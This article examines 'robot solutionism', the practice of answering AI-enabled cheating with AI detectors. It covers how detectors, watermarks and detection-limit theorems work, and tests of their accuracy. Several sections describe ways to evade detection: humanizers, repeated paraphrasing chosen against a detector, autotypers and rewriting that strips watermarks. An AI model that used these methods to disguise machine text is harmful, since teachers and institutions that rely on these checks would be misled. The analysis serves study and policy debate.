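# Robot solutionism: answering problems caused by AI with more AI

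## What robot solutionism means

Robot solutionism is a critical label for the tendency to answer a problem caused by AI with more AI. The robots are computer programs, and the usual example comes from schools and universities. A student has an AI system write an essay. The teacher plans to use a second program to estimate whether an AI wrote it. The student expects this and first runs the essay through a third program, which rewrites AI prose to pass for human work. A fourth program may then grade it. The student receives a mark without having practised writing, and perhaps without anyone having read the essay.

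People use each of these programs. The *Oman Observer*'s *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, described social media videos that market the rewriting tools to high school and college students. America Magazine described college instructors who have come to depend on ChatGPT to plan lessons and comment on student work.

The phrase "robot solutionism" has no known author. Critics of the practice call it a "technological fix" (a term from 1965), "solutionism" (which the writer Evgeny Morozov popularised in 2013) or an "arms race".

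### Detectors, humanizers and their errors

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes the essay by predicting one word-piece after another. An AI detector is software that estimates whether a text came from an LLM, and a humanizer is software that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing.

Two standard rates measure detection errors. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector labels as AI, and the false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it labels as human (Jabarian and Imas, 2025, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*).

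Suppose 100 students hand in essays and 20 of them used an LLM. The base rate, the share of essays that are AI-written, is 20%. An AI detector flags 15 of the 20 AI essays and 2 of the 80 human ones. Its false negative rate is 5 in 20, or 25%, and its false positive rate is 2 in 80, or 2.5%. The teacher sees 17 flags and can't tell from the flags alone which two are wrong.

If 10 of the 15 students whose AI essays were correctly flagged buy a humanizer that works, the detector flags only 5 AI essays and the same 2 human ones. The false positive rate is unchanged, but 2 of the 7 accused students are now innocent, up from 2 of 17. So when some students evade the detector, a flag becomes weaker evidence against everyone who receives one.

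An institution can decide in advance how much error it will tolerate, a limit Jabarian and Imas call a policy cap. They treat a false positive rate of 0.5% as stringent. At that rate, a detector still flags one honest essay in 200.

### From the technological fix to solutionism

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, coined "technological fix" in 1965. Johnston (2018) recounts in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* that one early prompt was the riots that August in Watts, a Black neighbourhood of Los Angeles. Two days after they ended, Weinberg wrote to a White House science adviser that riots seemed to come in the hottest weather, so the government might air-condition slum dwellings. He estimated that this would cost $40 million for some 150,000 homes. He admitted that the idea might sound cynical,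 but hoped it would lower the risk of riots long enough for deeper social changes to take effect.

Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, turned this into a general argument. A social problem exists because many individuals behave in ways that society does not accept, and solving it means persuading each of them to behave differently. Solving a technical problem takes far fewer decisions. Weinberg therefore looked for devices that would remove a social problem without changing anyone's attitudes, or would alter it enough to make it easier to solve. His examples included the intrauterine contraceptive device, which requires one decision from a woman while the pill requires one every day, and safer cars, which protect even drunk drivers.

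He was more open about the weaknesses than many of his critics remember. Technical solutions to social problems, he wrote, tend to be "incomplete and metastable, to replace one social problem with another". Something metastable holds only until a disturbance upsets it. His main example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought had imposed a fragile peace, and he proposed to address that fragility with more technology, in the form of civil defence. The historian Thomas Hughes, whom Johnston quotes, judged more harshly that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix."

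An AI detector fits awkwardly among Weinberg's examples. A safer car protects drivers whatever they intend, whereas a detector works largely by making students afraid of being caught. In that respect it is more like the bomb than the car, and its effect depends on what students believe about it.

Morozov shifted the criticism from proposed solutions to the way problems are defined. In his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, extracted in the magazine Policy Options, he defined solutionism as an ideology that recasts complex social situations as neatly defined problems with computable answers, or as processes that the right algorithm can optimise. He took the word from architecture and urban planning. In Schüll's interview *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, he recalled finding it late in the writing of the book and dropping his earlier phrase, "silicon mentality".

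Weinberg's critics asked whether a device could solve a problem, and Morozov added the question of whether anyone had described the problem correctly. He thought that much of what technologists call inefficiency or ambiguity is valuable. He granted, for example, that online courses in which thousands of students mark one another's work can deliver facts, but he argued that universities exist to teach critical thinking and that the courses had quietly replaced that aim with an easier one. In the interview, he also objected to apps that regulate citizens but leave unchanged the framework in which they act. Detectors are a close parallel, because they are used to police students while the assignment stays the same.

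*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) gave the idea a more practical form by listing several traps for people who build machine-learning software. One is the solutionism trap, the failure to see that the best answer may involve no technology. Designers fall into it because they start with a tool and widen it step by step to take in more of its surroundings, without asking whether to build it. Selbst and colleagues argued that modelling is the wrong approach where people still dispute the concept, or where the situation is too complex to capture. Authorship is now a disputed concept. Teachers disagree about whether a student who drafted an essay alone and had an AI polish the sentences has handed in AI writing, but a detector has to classify the essay one way or the other.

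"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" also describes a ripple effect trap, which is overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. For example, a judge who sees a computed risk score may defer to it because it looks rigorous. A teacher may treat an AI detector's percentage the same way, and students may change how they write to avoid being flagged.

### When technology made the problem

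Most of the problems Weinberg chose, such as desalinating seawater, could not adapt to their solutions. Students do adapt to AI detectors, and can buy humanizers to evade them. Detectors and humanizers use the same underlying technology, so an advance in language models may strengthen either.

Sometimes the same company offers tools for both detecting AI use and hiding it. The Oman Observer report gives the example of Grammarly, which began as a kind of strong spell-checker. It now offers professors an "authorship" tool that analyses a document's version history for signs of AI use, while offering students text generation, a humanizer, and a scan that finds and replaces phrases likely to set off a detector.

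Institutions can also withdraw some of the cause, which is not possible in a drought. Dan Cryer, who teaches English at a community college in Kansas, told NPR that working out whose writing he is reading has become a new kind of labour (Michigan Public, 2026). He said his own college adds to that labour by giving students access to AI tools.

The phrase "caused by AI" needs some qualification, because students copied and pasted from the internet long before chatbots. AI changed the evidence of cheating. In *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, Goldbach (2026) draws on a decade of building plagiarism software to explain this change. A copied paragraph had a source and a publication date, and a university could present both at a hearing. Generated text has neither, so the old technical fix for cheating stopped working and institutions looked for another.

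### Critics turn to ChatGPT

Gilliard and Rorabaugh (2023) applied the argument to ChatGPT within months of its release in November 2022. In *ChatGPT will lead colleges to increase student surveillance. Here's how*, an essay for the online magazine Slate, they imagined a classroom in which one AI sets the lesson, a second does the assignment for the student, and a third checks whether the student did it. "Loop complete; no humans needed," they wrote. They did not think this future inevitable, but they worried, as their title shows, that colleges would respond by watching students more closely.

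That spring, Turnitin added AI detection to its plagiarism checker, which it said 15,000 institutions used, and gave teachers no way to opt out, as Bogost (2023) reported in The Atlantic. *What Does YouTube Advise Students About Bypassing AI-Text Detection*, a study of the evasion advice students can find online, cites the company's later claim that it checked 200 million student papers in the first year.

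*Technology Solutionism and ChatGPT*, a 2023 post in the newsletter On EdTech, applied Morozov's term "solutionism" to the new products. Claims for AI detectors' accuracy then ranged from 26% to 98%, but the post's main concern was that teachers who rush to a tool stop asking what students are doing with AI and why. Some students were using it to find answers, others to outline an essay or hear the other side of an issue. The post advised teachers to assume that every student has an editor and a writing coach, and to grade the quality of thought.

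Muhlbauer was still making the same charge in 2026. *Writing Under Surveillance*, an essay from the City University of New York, quotes Morozov's line that solutionism "presumes rather than investigates the problems that it is trying to solve". Muhlbauer begins with a student whose instructor thought a paper was too clean to be the student's own. The student offered version histories as proof, and the instructor eventually dropped the accusation, with a warning about Grammarly and the thesaurus. Another student worried that revising a long paper to satisfy a detector would make the writing less mature, the kind of ripple effect Selbst and colleagues had in mind.

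Muhlbauer's essay relies on older evidence. Its most striking figure, that detectors flagged 61% of essays by non-native English speakers, comes from a 2023 Stanford experiment with seven detectors and 91 essays. Goldbach used the same figure in November 2026 without giving its date. The figure was a good reason to distrust detectors in 2023, but it is poor evidence about those on sale now.

### The three claims

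Morozov noticed that his objections resembled those that conservatives raise against every reform. The social theorist Albert Hirschman had sorted such objections into perversity (the reform makes things worse), futility (it achieves nothing) and jeopardy (it endangers something already won). Anyone can raise these objections against any change, so they are convincing only when evidence supports them. The case against answering AI with AI consists of three claims that evidence can support or undermine.

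Unreliability is the claim that the tools make too many mistakes for anyone to act on their results. It covers false accusations, missed cases and Goldbach's complaint that a detector produces a number but no explanation for it. Muhlbauer cites a teaching centre's calculation that a 1% false positive rate across 22.35 million first-year college essays would produce 223,500 false flags a year. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that students wrote all the essays themselves and that a detector checked every one. Meeting the 0.5% cap would halve it. But in Jabarian and Imas's tests of August 2025, Pangram had false positive and false negative rates close to zero, and it was the only one of the four detectors to meet that cap without losing its ability to catch AI text.

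Escalation is the claim that people answer each tool with a counter-tool until the benefit is gone. The James G. Martin Center (2023), a US higher-education policy institute, predicted a "costly, never-ending, and largely futile arms race", because chatbots would improve along with detectors. Part of this has happened. When teachers began to check version histories for large blocks of pasted text, companies released autotypers, which enter an AI essay into a document at human typing speed and add invented typos and corrections. Jenny Maxwell, head of education at the company that makes Grammarly, called the race a dead end: "Bigger cat, bigger mouse." Her company sells to both sides and would benefit from the alternative she recommends, which is to accept that people will write in partnership with AI.

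But a counter-tool proves the claim only if it works well enough to cancel the detector's benefit. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram held up against humanizers such as StealthGPT, while the other detectors' results varied from case to case. Ten months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* that humanizers and autotypers were beating the detectors. These accounts may both be right, because autotypers target a different check.

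The "treating the symptom" objection holds that even a perfect tool would leave the real problem unsolved. Constantin locates that problem in what schools chose to measure. Cryer explains why this matters by comparing the use of AI to write a college essay to bringing a forklift to the gym, where moving the weights was never the point. A detector can establish that a student used AI, but it cannot make the assignment worth doing or tell a teacher why the student avoided it. Defenders of detection therefore cannot answer this objection by making detectors more accurate.

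### What the defenders reply

Their first answer is that a partial tool can still be worth having. Weinberg conceded that technology would never replace social reform, but argued that it gives reformers more options and, above all, more time. Newberry's *Technological Fix* notes that two years later the sociologist Amitai Etzioni made a similar case for using technology on the symptoms of urgent social problems. Not everyone who uses a detector is a solutionist, either. Hill's *Do All Problems Have Technical Fixes?* (2024) describes tech solutionism as the notion that all problems have tractable technical fixes, and a teacher can run an essay through a detector without believing that.

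Doing nothing about AI cheating also harms students. Those who write an essay unaided compete for grades with those who did not, and those who skip the exercise lose what it was meant to teach. On EdTech criticized AI detectors but insisted that cheating is a real problem for this reason. Goldbach cites research, published in November 2026 by England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, and the sector body Advance HE, which found that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement of their own, sometimes in minutes. The research drew on 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions.

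Few of the critics recommend doing nothing, and Morozov said outright that he did not. Most of them want universities to change how they assess students, so the dispute is about whether detectors make that reform more or less likely. Weinberg thought a fix could contain a problem while slower changes took effect. Morozov, in the Policy Options extract, expected a quick, cheap remedy to draw support away from more demanding projects, because administrators watch costs. The record of universities that bought detectors in 2023 is evidence about who was right. The James G. Martin Center guessed at the time that colleges would choose the arms race, because higher education resists change.

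## How AI detectors work and what theory says about their limits

An AI detector usually has only the finished text to work with. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026), a study of how detectors cope with rewritten text, separates passive methods, which infer authorship from the text alone, from active methods, which need help from the company behind the language model. Detectors that a school can buy off the shelf are passive. Some score how predictable the words are, and others are neural networks that have learned from examples what AI writing looks like. The main active method is the watermark.

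### Scoring how predictable the words are

Before an LLM picks the next word-piece, or token, it gives every candidate a probability. A detector can run the same calculation on an essay that already exists. It passes the essay through a language model of its own and records how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. Perplexity turns those probabilities into a single number:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

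N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. The perplexity is 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and 50 if every token had a probability of one in fifty. LLMs mostly pick likely words, so their prose tends to have low perplexity, and perplexity-based detectors flag any text that falls below a threshold. Many also measure how much perplexity varies through the text, which developers call burstiness, because people tend to mix predictable and odd sentences more than LLMs do.

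DetectGPT, a research tool from 2023, makes many slightly altered copies of a passage and checks whether they are less probable than the original. LLMs tend to choose likely wording, so most changes to their text lower its probability, whereas changes to human text may raise or lower it. Some newer tools ask an LLM to rewrite the passage and count the edits, because earlier research reported by Perrone and Romano found that LLMs change AI text less than human text.

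Perplexity detectors work best when they use the same model that wrote the text. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, point out that nobody outside the company can calculate exact perplexity for a closed model such as the ones behind ChatGPT, so detectors use a substitute. Human writing can also have low perplexity. LLMs have the Declaration of Independence in their training data and can predict it almost word for word, so perplexity detectors classify it as AI writing. Emi and Spero suggest that detectors in 2023 flagged so many essays by non-native speakers because the essays used plain vocabulary.

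Detectors are also easy to evade. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had a second model paraphrase AI-written news passages five times in a row. The passages' average perplexity rose from about 5 to almost 9, and the scores from detectors that measure predictability became nearly useless.

### Training a classifier on matched pairs

Emi and Spero work for Pangram Labs, whose detector, Pangram, is instead a neural network trained on labelled examples, much as a spam filter is. They began with about 28 million documents written by people, none later than 2021, so that the human examples would contain little or no chatbot text.

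The AI-written texts used to train a detector can be made with mirror prompts, which ask an LLM for a text that matches a particular human document in topic and length. *DAMAGE* (2025), a paper on humanizers, gives examples. For a restaurant review, the prompt names the business, the star rating and the word count. For a student essay, one prompt asks the LLM to suggest a title, and another asks for an essay of the same length under that title. Without such matching, a network trained on human film reviews and AI essays might learn only to tell reviews from essays.

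A simple version of this training stalls early because the network learns only from mistakes, and most pairs are so easy to separate that it soon makes almost none. Emi and Spero therefore run the half-trained network over the whole human pool and collect the documents that it wrongly labels as AI. They have an LLM write a mirror of each one, add both texts to the training set and train again. This is called hard negative mining, where "negative" means human. Emi (2025) explains in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* that these documents are by people who happen to write like an LLM. He estimates that a network can reach about 99% accuracy from the easy patterns, and the rest comes from the hard cases.

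The company also penalises the network much more heavily during training for mislabelling a human text than for missing an AI one. Finally, it checks the results on millions of documents to set the threshold, the score above which the product labels a text as AI.

Classifiers can learn to detect flaws in their training data instead of signs of AI writing. Emi describes an early failure with Wikipedia articles, in which the network did very well on the company's large test set but badly on articles that staff had collected by hand. Earlier processing had garbled the phonetic spelling of names in the large set's human articles, and the network had learned to detect the garbling. A test set that shares a flaw with the training data won't reveal it, so an outside test on fresh texts is more informative than a vendor's own figure.

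A classifier can be trained on samples of LLM output without help from the LLMs' makers, but it recognizes only text that resembles those samples. Sadasivan and colleagues thought that developers would have to retrain such detectors for every new model. In 2024, however, Emi and Spero found that Pangram caught more than 99% of the text from seven open models not used in its training. Accuracy also depends on length and genre. Emi advises against checking single sentences, bullet points or highly formulaic text, and reports a false positive rate for recipes more than 50 times the rate for academic essays. The classifier's output is a score that nobody can trace back to a sentence and a reason that a student could contest.

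### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model puts into its text so that the text can be recognised later. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known design in 2023. Before the model picks each token, a pseudorandom generator uses a secret key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary into a red list and a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens. The program then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount δ, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) describes, and the model picks as usual. The lists change from one token to the next, so the watermark doesn't noticeably favour any one word.

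Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists for any text and count the green tokens. An unmarked text of T tokens should contain about γT of them. If the actual count is g, the usual test, which *BiMark* (2025) describes, is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is how much the count normally varies by chance. For a passage of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary green, T = 200 and γ = 0.5, so chance gives about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If the passage contains 140 green tokens, then z = 40/7.07 ≈ 5.7. An unmarked passage would reach that count less than once in 100 million tries. A passage of 20 tokens with the same 70% share of green has a z of only 1.8, and luck alone produces a count that high about one time in 17.

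The calculation treats tokens as independent, which isn't quite true, since writers repeat phrases and the green tokens in them. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the z-test flagged unmarked texts more often than its theoretical rate allows. A large δ strengthens the signal and makes the watermark harder to remove, but it also forces the model into worse word choices.

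Newer designs try to avoid that drawback. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that future versions of its model Claude would carry a watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, doesn't favour any list of words. An LLM normally uses a random number to choose among several sensible next words. With the watermark, Claude uses the key and the last few words instead. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of dice. The game plays the same, but someone who knows the digits can check the record of moves against them afterwards.

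The watermark can exist only where the model had a choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so factual statements carry little of the signal. Most computer code also carries little of it. If Claude only corrects the grammar in a student's essay, the few words it changed may be too few to detect. A complete rewrite removes the mark. A positive result shows that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the essay or heavily edited the student's own.

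### Who has to cooperate

Perplexity scoring doesn't need the help of the model's maker, though it works better with access to the model. Classifiers need only the model's output, which anyone can generate. Watermarking needs the maker both to insert the mark and to check for it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company now marks text from all its current models. But its text checker is still in private preview, and regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations can apply for access. Every company has its own key, so a university checking an essay for watermarks would need access to each company's checker.

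Outsiders can't easily check for a watermark themselves. For *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) spent a week in September prompting Claude models to see whether someone without the key could at least detect the watermark's presence. A published test found no watermark in any of the ten initial set-ups, on a model that Anthropic says it marks. This was possibly because the program skips the watermark wherever the model repeats words from the prompt, and the test relied on such repetition. A redesigned test did find a pattern, but the model refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals clustered in a way that disqualified the result under rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. Anthropic later began marking two comparison models, and one of them then showed the same pattern, which suggests but doesn't prove that the watermark caused it.

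Sadasivan and colleagues pointed out that watermarks only prevent misuse if every major model has one, because a student can otherwise switch to a model that doesn't. They also considered having the company store everything its model writes and search the archive for a match. That would be bad for privacy, and a hostile teacher could abuse it by asking the model to paraphrase a student's honest essay. The archive would store the paraphrase, and the search would then match the student's essay to it.

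### The argument that detection must fail

Sadasivan and colleagues also asked how well a detector could do using any method. Their answer depends on how much human and AI writing overlap, which they measure with total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest gap, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a person's text falls in the set and the probability that an AI's text does. It is 0 if people and AI write every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

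A detector with a fixed threshold flags a fixed set of texts, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI and human text. If TV is 0.2 and a detector flags 1% of human texts, it can catch at most 21% of AI texts.

Researchers often sum up a detector's performance at all possible thresholds in one figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human text, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Applying the same limit at every threshold gives the theorem of Sadasivan and colleagues:

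AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. For a detector to catch 90% of AI text while flagging 1% of human text, TV must be at least 0.89.

The theorem is sound and covers every detection method, including those not yet invented, but it does not determine the value of TV. The pessimistic conclusion depends on a separate assumption, that better LLMs imitate people more closely and so lower TV. Sadasivan and colleagues called this intuitive but admitted that it is very hard to measure, and offered two small tests. They first trained neural networks of increasing size on an artificial language with three-token sentences, where they could compute TV exactly, and it fell as the networks grew. They then compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, merging all tokens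 into five groups because real vocabularies are too large for such a calculation. The estimated TV again fell as the model grew.

Neither test closely resembles a modern chatbot. Merging the vocabulary into five groups can only hide differences, so the GPT-2 estimates are lower than the true distances. GPT-2 was also trained only to imitate web text, while companies train chatbots further to answer in a particular way. Anthropic, for example, notes that AI models use the word "quietly" far more than one might expect.

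The inequality also implies that if a detector does very well, TV must be large. In the main comparison that Jabarian and Imas ran in 2025, Pangram's AUROC never fell below 0.9979 for any genre or model. If their samples were representative, TV was at least 0.93 for all of those texts. So two more years of progress in LLMs had not made text straight from the model hard to tell from human writing, contrary to what the assumption would suggest. If a student runs an essay through a humanizer, or has a model copy the style of earlier essays, the text comes from a different distribution, and its TV may be much smaller.

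Watermarks avoid this problem by deliberately making AI text statistically different from human text. For someone who holds the key, the total variation distance (TV) between the two can be close to 1 even if the text is otherwise indistinguishable from a person's. Paraphrasing reduces this distance.

### The reply: read more text

A month later, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), from the same department at the University of Maryland, replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They accepted the theorem but objected that people had read it as if a detector had to decide from a single sample.

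Suppose, for example, that 60% of the sentences an AI writes have some feature, such as a balanced pair of clauses, and 40% of human sentences do. A single sentence is poor evidence, because TV on this feature is only 0.2. But an essay of 100 sentences should contain about 60 such sentences if an AI wrote it and about 40 if a person did. A detector that flags every essay with more than 50 would wrongly flag fewer than 2% of human essays and miss fewer than 3% of AI ones.

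Chakraborty and colleagues proved the general version. If the samples are independent, TV for the whole collection approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. They also worked out how many samples the best possible detector needs to reach an AUROC of ε when the TV for one sample is δ. The number grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) × log(1/(1−ε))

If better LLMs halve the distance δ, a detector needs four times as much text to do as well as before. Detection becomes impossible only if δ is exactly zero, which Chakraborty and colleagues think is very unlikely because people differ so much from one another.

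Their experiments used news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs with matching AI text. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it had two samples from the same source instead of one. OpenAI's detector of the time went from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to about 90% as the passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered its performance by around 15%, but longer passages still helped.

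The two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues' bound holds for texts of any length. If TV means the distance between whole essays, the bound already includes the benefit of length, and Chakraborty and colleagues show why that distance may be large even when single sentences look alike.

The reply also relies on assumptions that student essays don't fit well. The proof is about the best possible detector, which uses the exact probability that a person or an AI would write any given text. Real detectors only approximate these probabilities. The proof also requires all the samples to come from the same source, which isn't the case when a student writes three paragraphs and generates two. Finally, it assumes the samples are independent, but sentences on one topic resemble each other, so each new one adds less information. A second theorem in the same paper accounts for this by raising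 the number of samples required.

The paper's motivating example was a suspicious Twitter account, which may supply hundreds of posts, whereas a teacher has one essay of a set length. Pooling a term's essays helps only if the student wrote them all the same way, so it doesn't help with a student who wrote five essays and then panicked and used AI for the sixth.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose that detection works to some known degree. A teacher who receives a flag still needs the probability that the flagged essay is AI-written, which is a different number from the detector's accuracy. Bayes' rule connects them. If p is the base rate, r is the share of AI essays that the detector catches and f is its false positive rate, then

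share of flags that are right = p·r / ( p·r + (1−p)·f )

For a university with 10,000 essays, the arithmetic comes out as follows.

| AI-written essays | AI essays caught | Human essays flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 1% | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 20% | 60% | 4% | 1,200 | 320 | 79% |
| 2% | 60% | 4% | 120 | 392 | 23% |

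A flag is strong evidence in the top row, but in the bottom row more than three out of four flagged students are innocent. The difference depends on both the detector's accuracy and the share of students who used AI. When a university runs the same good detector in two courses, 4% of the flags can be wrong in one and 35% in the other, only because fewer students in the second course used AI.

The rule is easier to use in the form of odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by r/f, which is 90 for the better detector in the table and 15 for the worse one. If a teacher runs the worse detector on every essay and 2% are AI-written, the odds start at 1 to 49, and a flag raises them only to 15 to 49. Checking every essay is the least favourable way to use a detector. A teacher who already has a good reason for suspicion, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist, starts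 from higher odds, so the same flag results in much higher odds.

Nobody knows the base rate exactly, so the last column is always an estimate. That uncertainty matters much less when the false positive rate is very low. At Emi's figure of 1 in 10,000, more than 99% of flags would be correct even if the base rate were 2%.

Even if a detector flags two essays by the same student, both flags could be errors. Two false flags would be very unlikely if errors were random, but a student whose natural style resembles an LLM's is likely to be flagged again for the same reason.

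### The policy cap

An institution can't control the base rate, but it can raise the threshold to make fewer false accusations. It will then miss more AI essays. Choosing a threshold is difficult because each product scores on its own private scale, so a 0.8 from one company doesn't mean the same thing as a 0.8 from another.

The policy cap that Jabarian and Imas propose avoids this problem because it limits an error rate, not a score. If the cap is a false positive rate of 0.5%, the institution runs each detector on texts it knows people wrote and adjusts that detector's threshold until it flags no more than 0.5% of them. The institution then compares how much AI text each detector still catches. The cap can reveal differences between detectors that otherwise look alike. In the 2025 tests, GPTZero did well with a cap of 1% but could meet a cap of 0.5% only by flagging nothing.

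A cap limits the share of honest students whom the detector flags, but the share of flags that are wrong still depends on how many essays are AI-written. Suppose an institution wants 95% of its flags to be right and has a detector that catches 90% of AI essays. If 20% of essays are AI-written, a cap of about 1.2% is enough. If only 2% are, the cap has to be about 0.1%. The cap's reliability also depends on the sample used to set it. Jabarian and Imas used reviews, blogs, news, novels and résumés, so a university that wants to rely on a cap should set it using its own students' writing.

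They recommend a strict cap for education, partly because it makes students who only used a program such as Grammarly to tidy their sentences less likely to be flagged. But it also lets through more work written entirely by AI. And it uses the threshold to decide which kinds of help are acceptable, a question about rules that a score can't really settle.

### When a perfect flag isn't enough

In June 2026, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman presented a small model of this problem in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* She considered an academic conference that rejects papers because Pangram labels them as entirely AI-generated, and asked whether the rejections would make sense even if the detector were nearly perfect.

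Her answer depends on three types of author. Type A authors have their own ideas and do a lot of the writing themselves. Type B authors leave much of both the thinking and the writing to AI. Type C authors have their own ideas but get an AI to write them up, through extensive prompting. The conference wants to keep out type B. The detector reacts to the wording, so it flags B and C alike and almost never flags A. The probability that a flagged paper comes from a type B author is therefore about

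p_B / (p_B + p_C)

where p_B and p_C are the shares of those authors among everyone who submits. Hullman supposed that A and B make up 40% each and C 20%. Then a flagged paper comes from a type B author with a probability of 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

Whether to reject depends on how bad each mistake is. If turning away an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting through an unacceptable one, the conference should reject only when the probability of type B is above two thirds. Here it is exactly two thirds. If type C rises to 25% at the expense of type A, the probability falls to 62%, which is below the threshold. If a wrongful rejection is instead three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%. In both cases the conference shouldn't reject on the flag alone, even though the detector is right about who wrote the words.

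Hullman stressed that she had made up the proportions. The model is useful for showing which facts matter, but improving the detector wouldn't establish any of them. The model also leaves out authors who take their ideas from AI but write the paper themselves, and a detector that analyzes wording can't catch them.

Hullman's assumption that the detector flags types B and C equally often may not hold. When Perrone and Romano tested research detectors, two of them caught more than 90% of text that came straight from an LLM but only 31% and 15% of human text that an LLM had rewritten. An author who has an AI rewrite a full draft resembles type C. If a detector caught 91% of type B and 31% of type C, then under Hullman's proportions about 85% of flagged papers would come from type B and rejection would be justified, so a detector that misses heavily assisted writing is more useful to this conference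 than one that catches it.

Schools are in a different position, as Hullman herself says, because students learn to think by writing their ideas down. In a writing course, types B and C have both skipped that exercise, so a reliable flag gives the teacher the information they need. In a physics course that uses a report to check whether students understood an experiment, type C may have done nothing wrong that matters, and the teacher has the same problem as the conference.

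### Does the race have a resting point?

Hullman also reports an objection to detection as such, that the two sides "will never reach an equilibrium". Anyone trying to evade a detector on the market can test text against it. Sadasivan and colleagues made ten paraphrases of each AI passage and kept the one that scored lowest on the detector, which evaded detection more often than a single paraphrase did. Humanizer companies can do the same on a large scale. Detector companies can buy the humanizers and train on their output, which gives humanizer companies a reason to change their products, and those changes give detector companies a reason to retrain.

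Jabarian and Imas also expect a continuous arms race, and want regular published audits of detectors, similar to bank stress tests. But neither they nor Hullman model the contest as a game between two sides, which Jabarian and Imas explicitly leave to future work. So the claim that no equilibrium exists is a forecast. It would be wrong if there were a state in which neither side could gain by changing what it does, even if cheating continued.

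One way to get there is to make evasion more trouble than it is worth. In the terms of the theorem, the TV between human essays and humanized AI essays would have to stay large at the length teachers set, unless the rewriting also damaged the essay. The evidence from 2023 was discouraging, since human judges rated the content of 70% of the paraphrases as well preserved, and Sadasivan and colleagues expected paraphrasers to improve. Pangram's resistance to the humanizer StealthGPT in 2025 was more encouraging. The time involved could also deter students, since writing an essay may be no more trouble than spending an evening checking and repairing a humanized one.

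A university that keeps submitted essays can check them again with newer detectors, so students would have to evade software that doesn't exist yet. This deters them only if the university is willing to reopen old marks, which would create other problems.

Watermarks could also end the race, but only if every capable model had one, including models that people can download and alter. Teachers would also need access to all the checkers, and the marks would have to survive paraphrasing by any model that leaves no mark of its own. The EU's rules have brought the large commercial developers closer to meeting the first condition, but not the downloadable models, whose users can switch a watermark off.

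The race would also reach an equilibrium at the other extreme, if TV shrank almost to nothing for essays of ordinary length. Detectors would then be useless, nobody would need a humanizer, and an essay's prose would no longer be evidence of who wrote it.

Hullman notes that writers who read a lot of AI text may come to write more like it. Detector makers take most of their human examples from before ChatGPT, because nobody can be sure that people wrote the later ones. Pangram trained on documents from 2021 and earlier, and Jabarian and Imas tested on human texts from before 2020. If today's students write more like an LLM than the people in those collections did, the published false positive rates understate how often detectors wrongly flag these students. The only way to find out is to collect new essays that students write under supervision.

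## Controlled tests of AI detectors

Researchers test a detector by running it on texts whose origin they know and counting the mistakes. The most quoted results date from 2023 and apply to an earlier generation of software.

### The tests of 2023

In 2023, Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 detectors, not including Pangram, and concluded that such tools were "neither accurate nor reliable". The online publication Indicator quoted that conclusion in 2026, but only to describe an earlier time when AI text detection was "essentially useless".

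In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL is an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the American essays but flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

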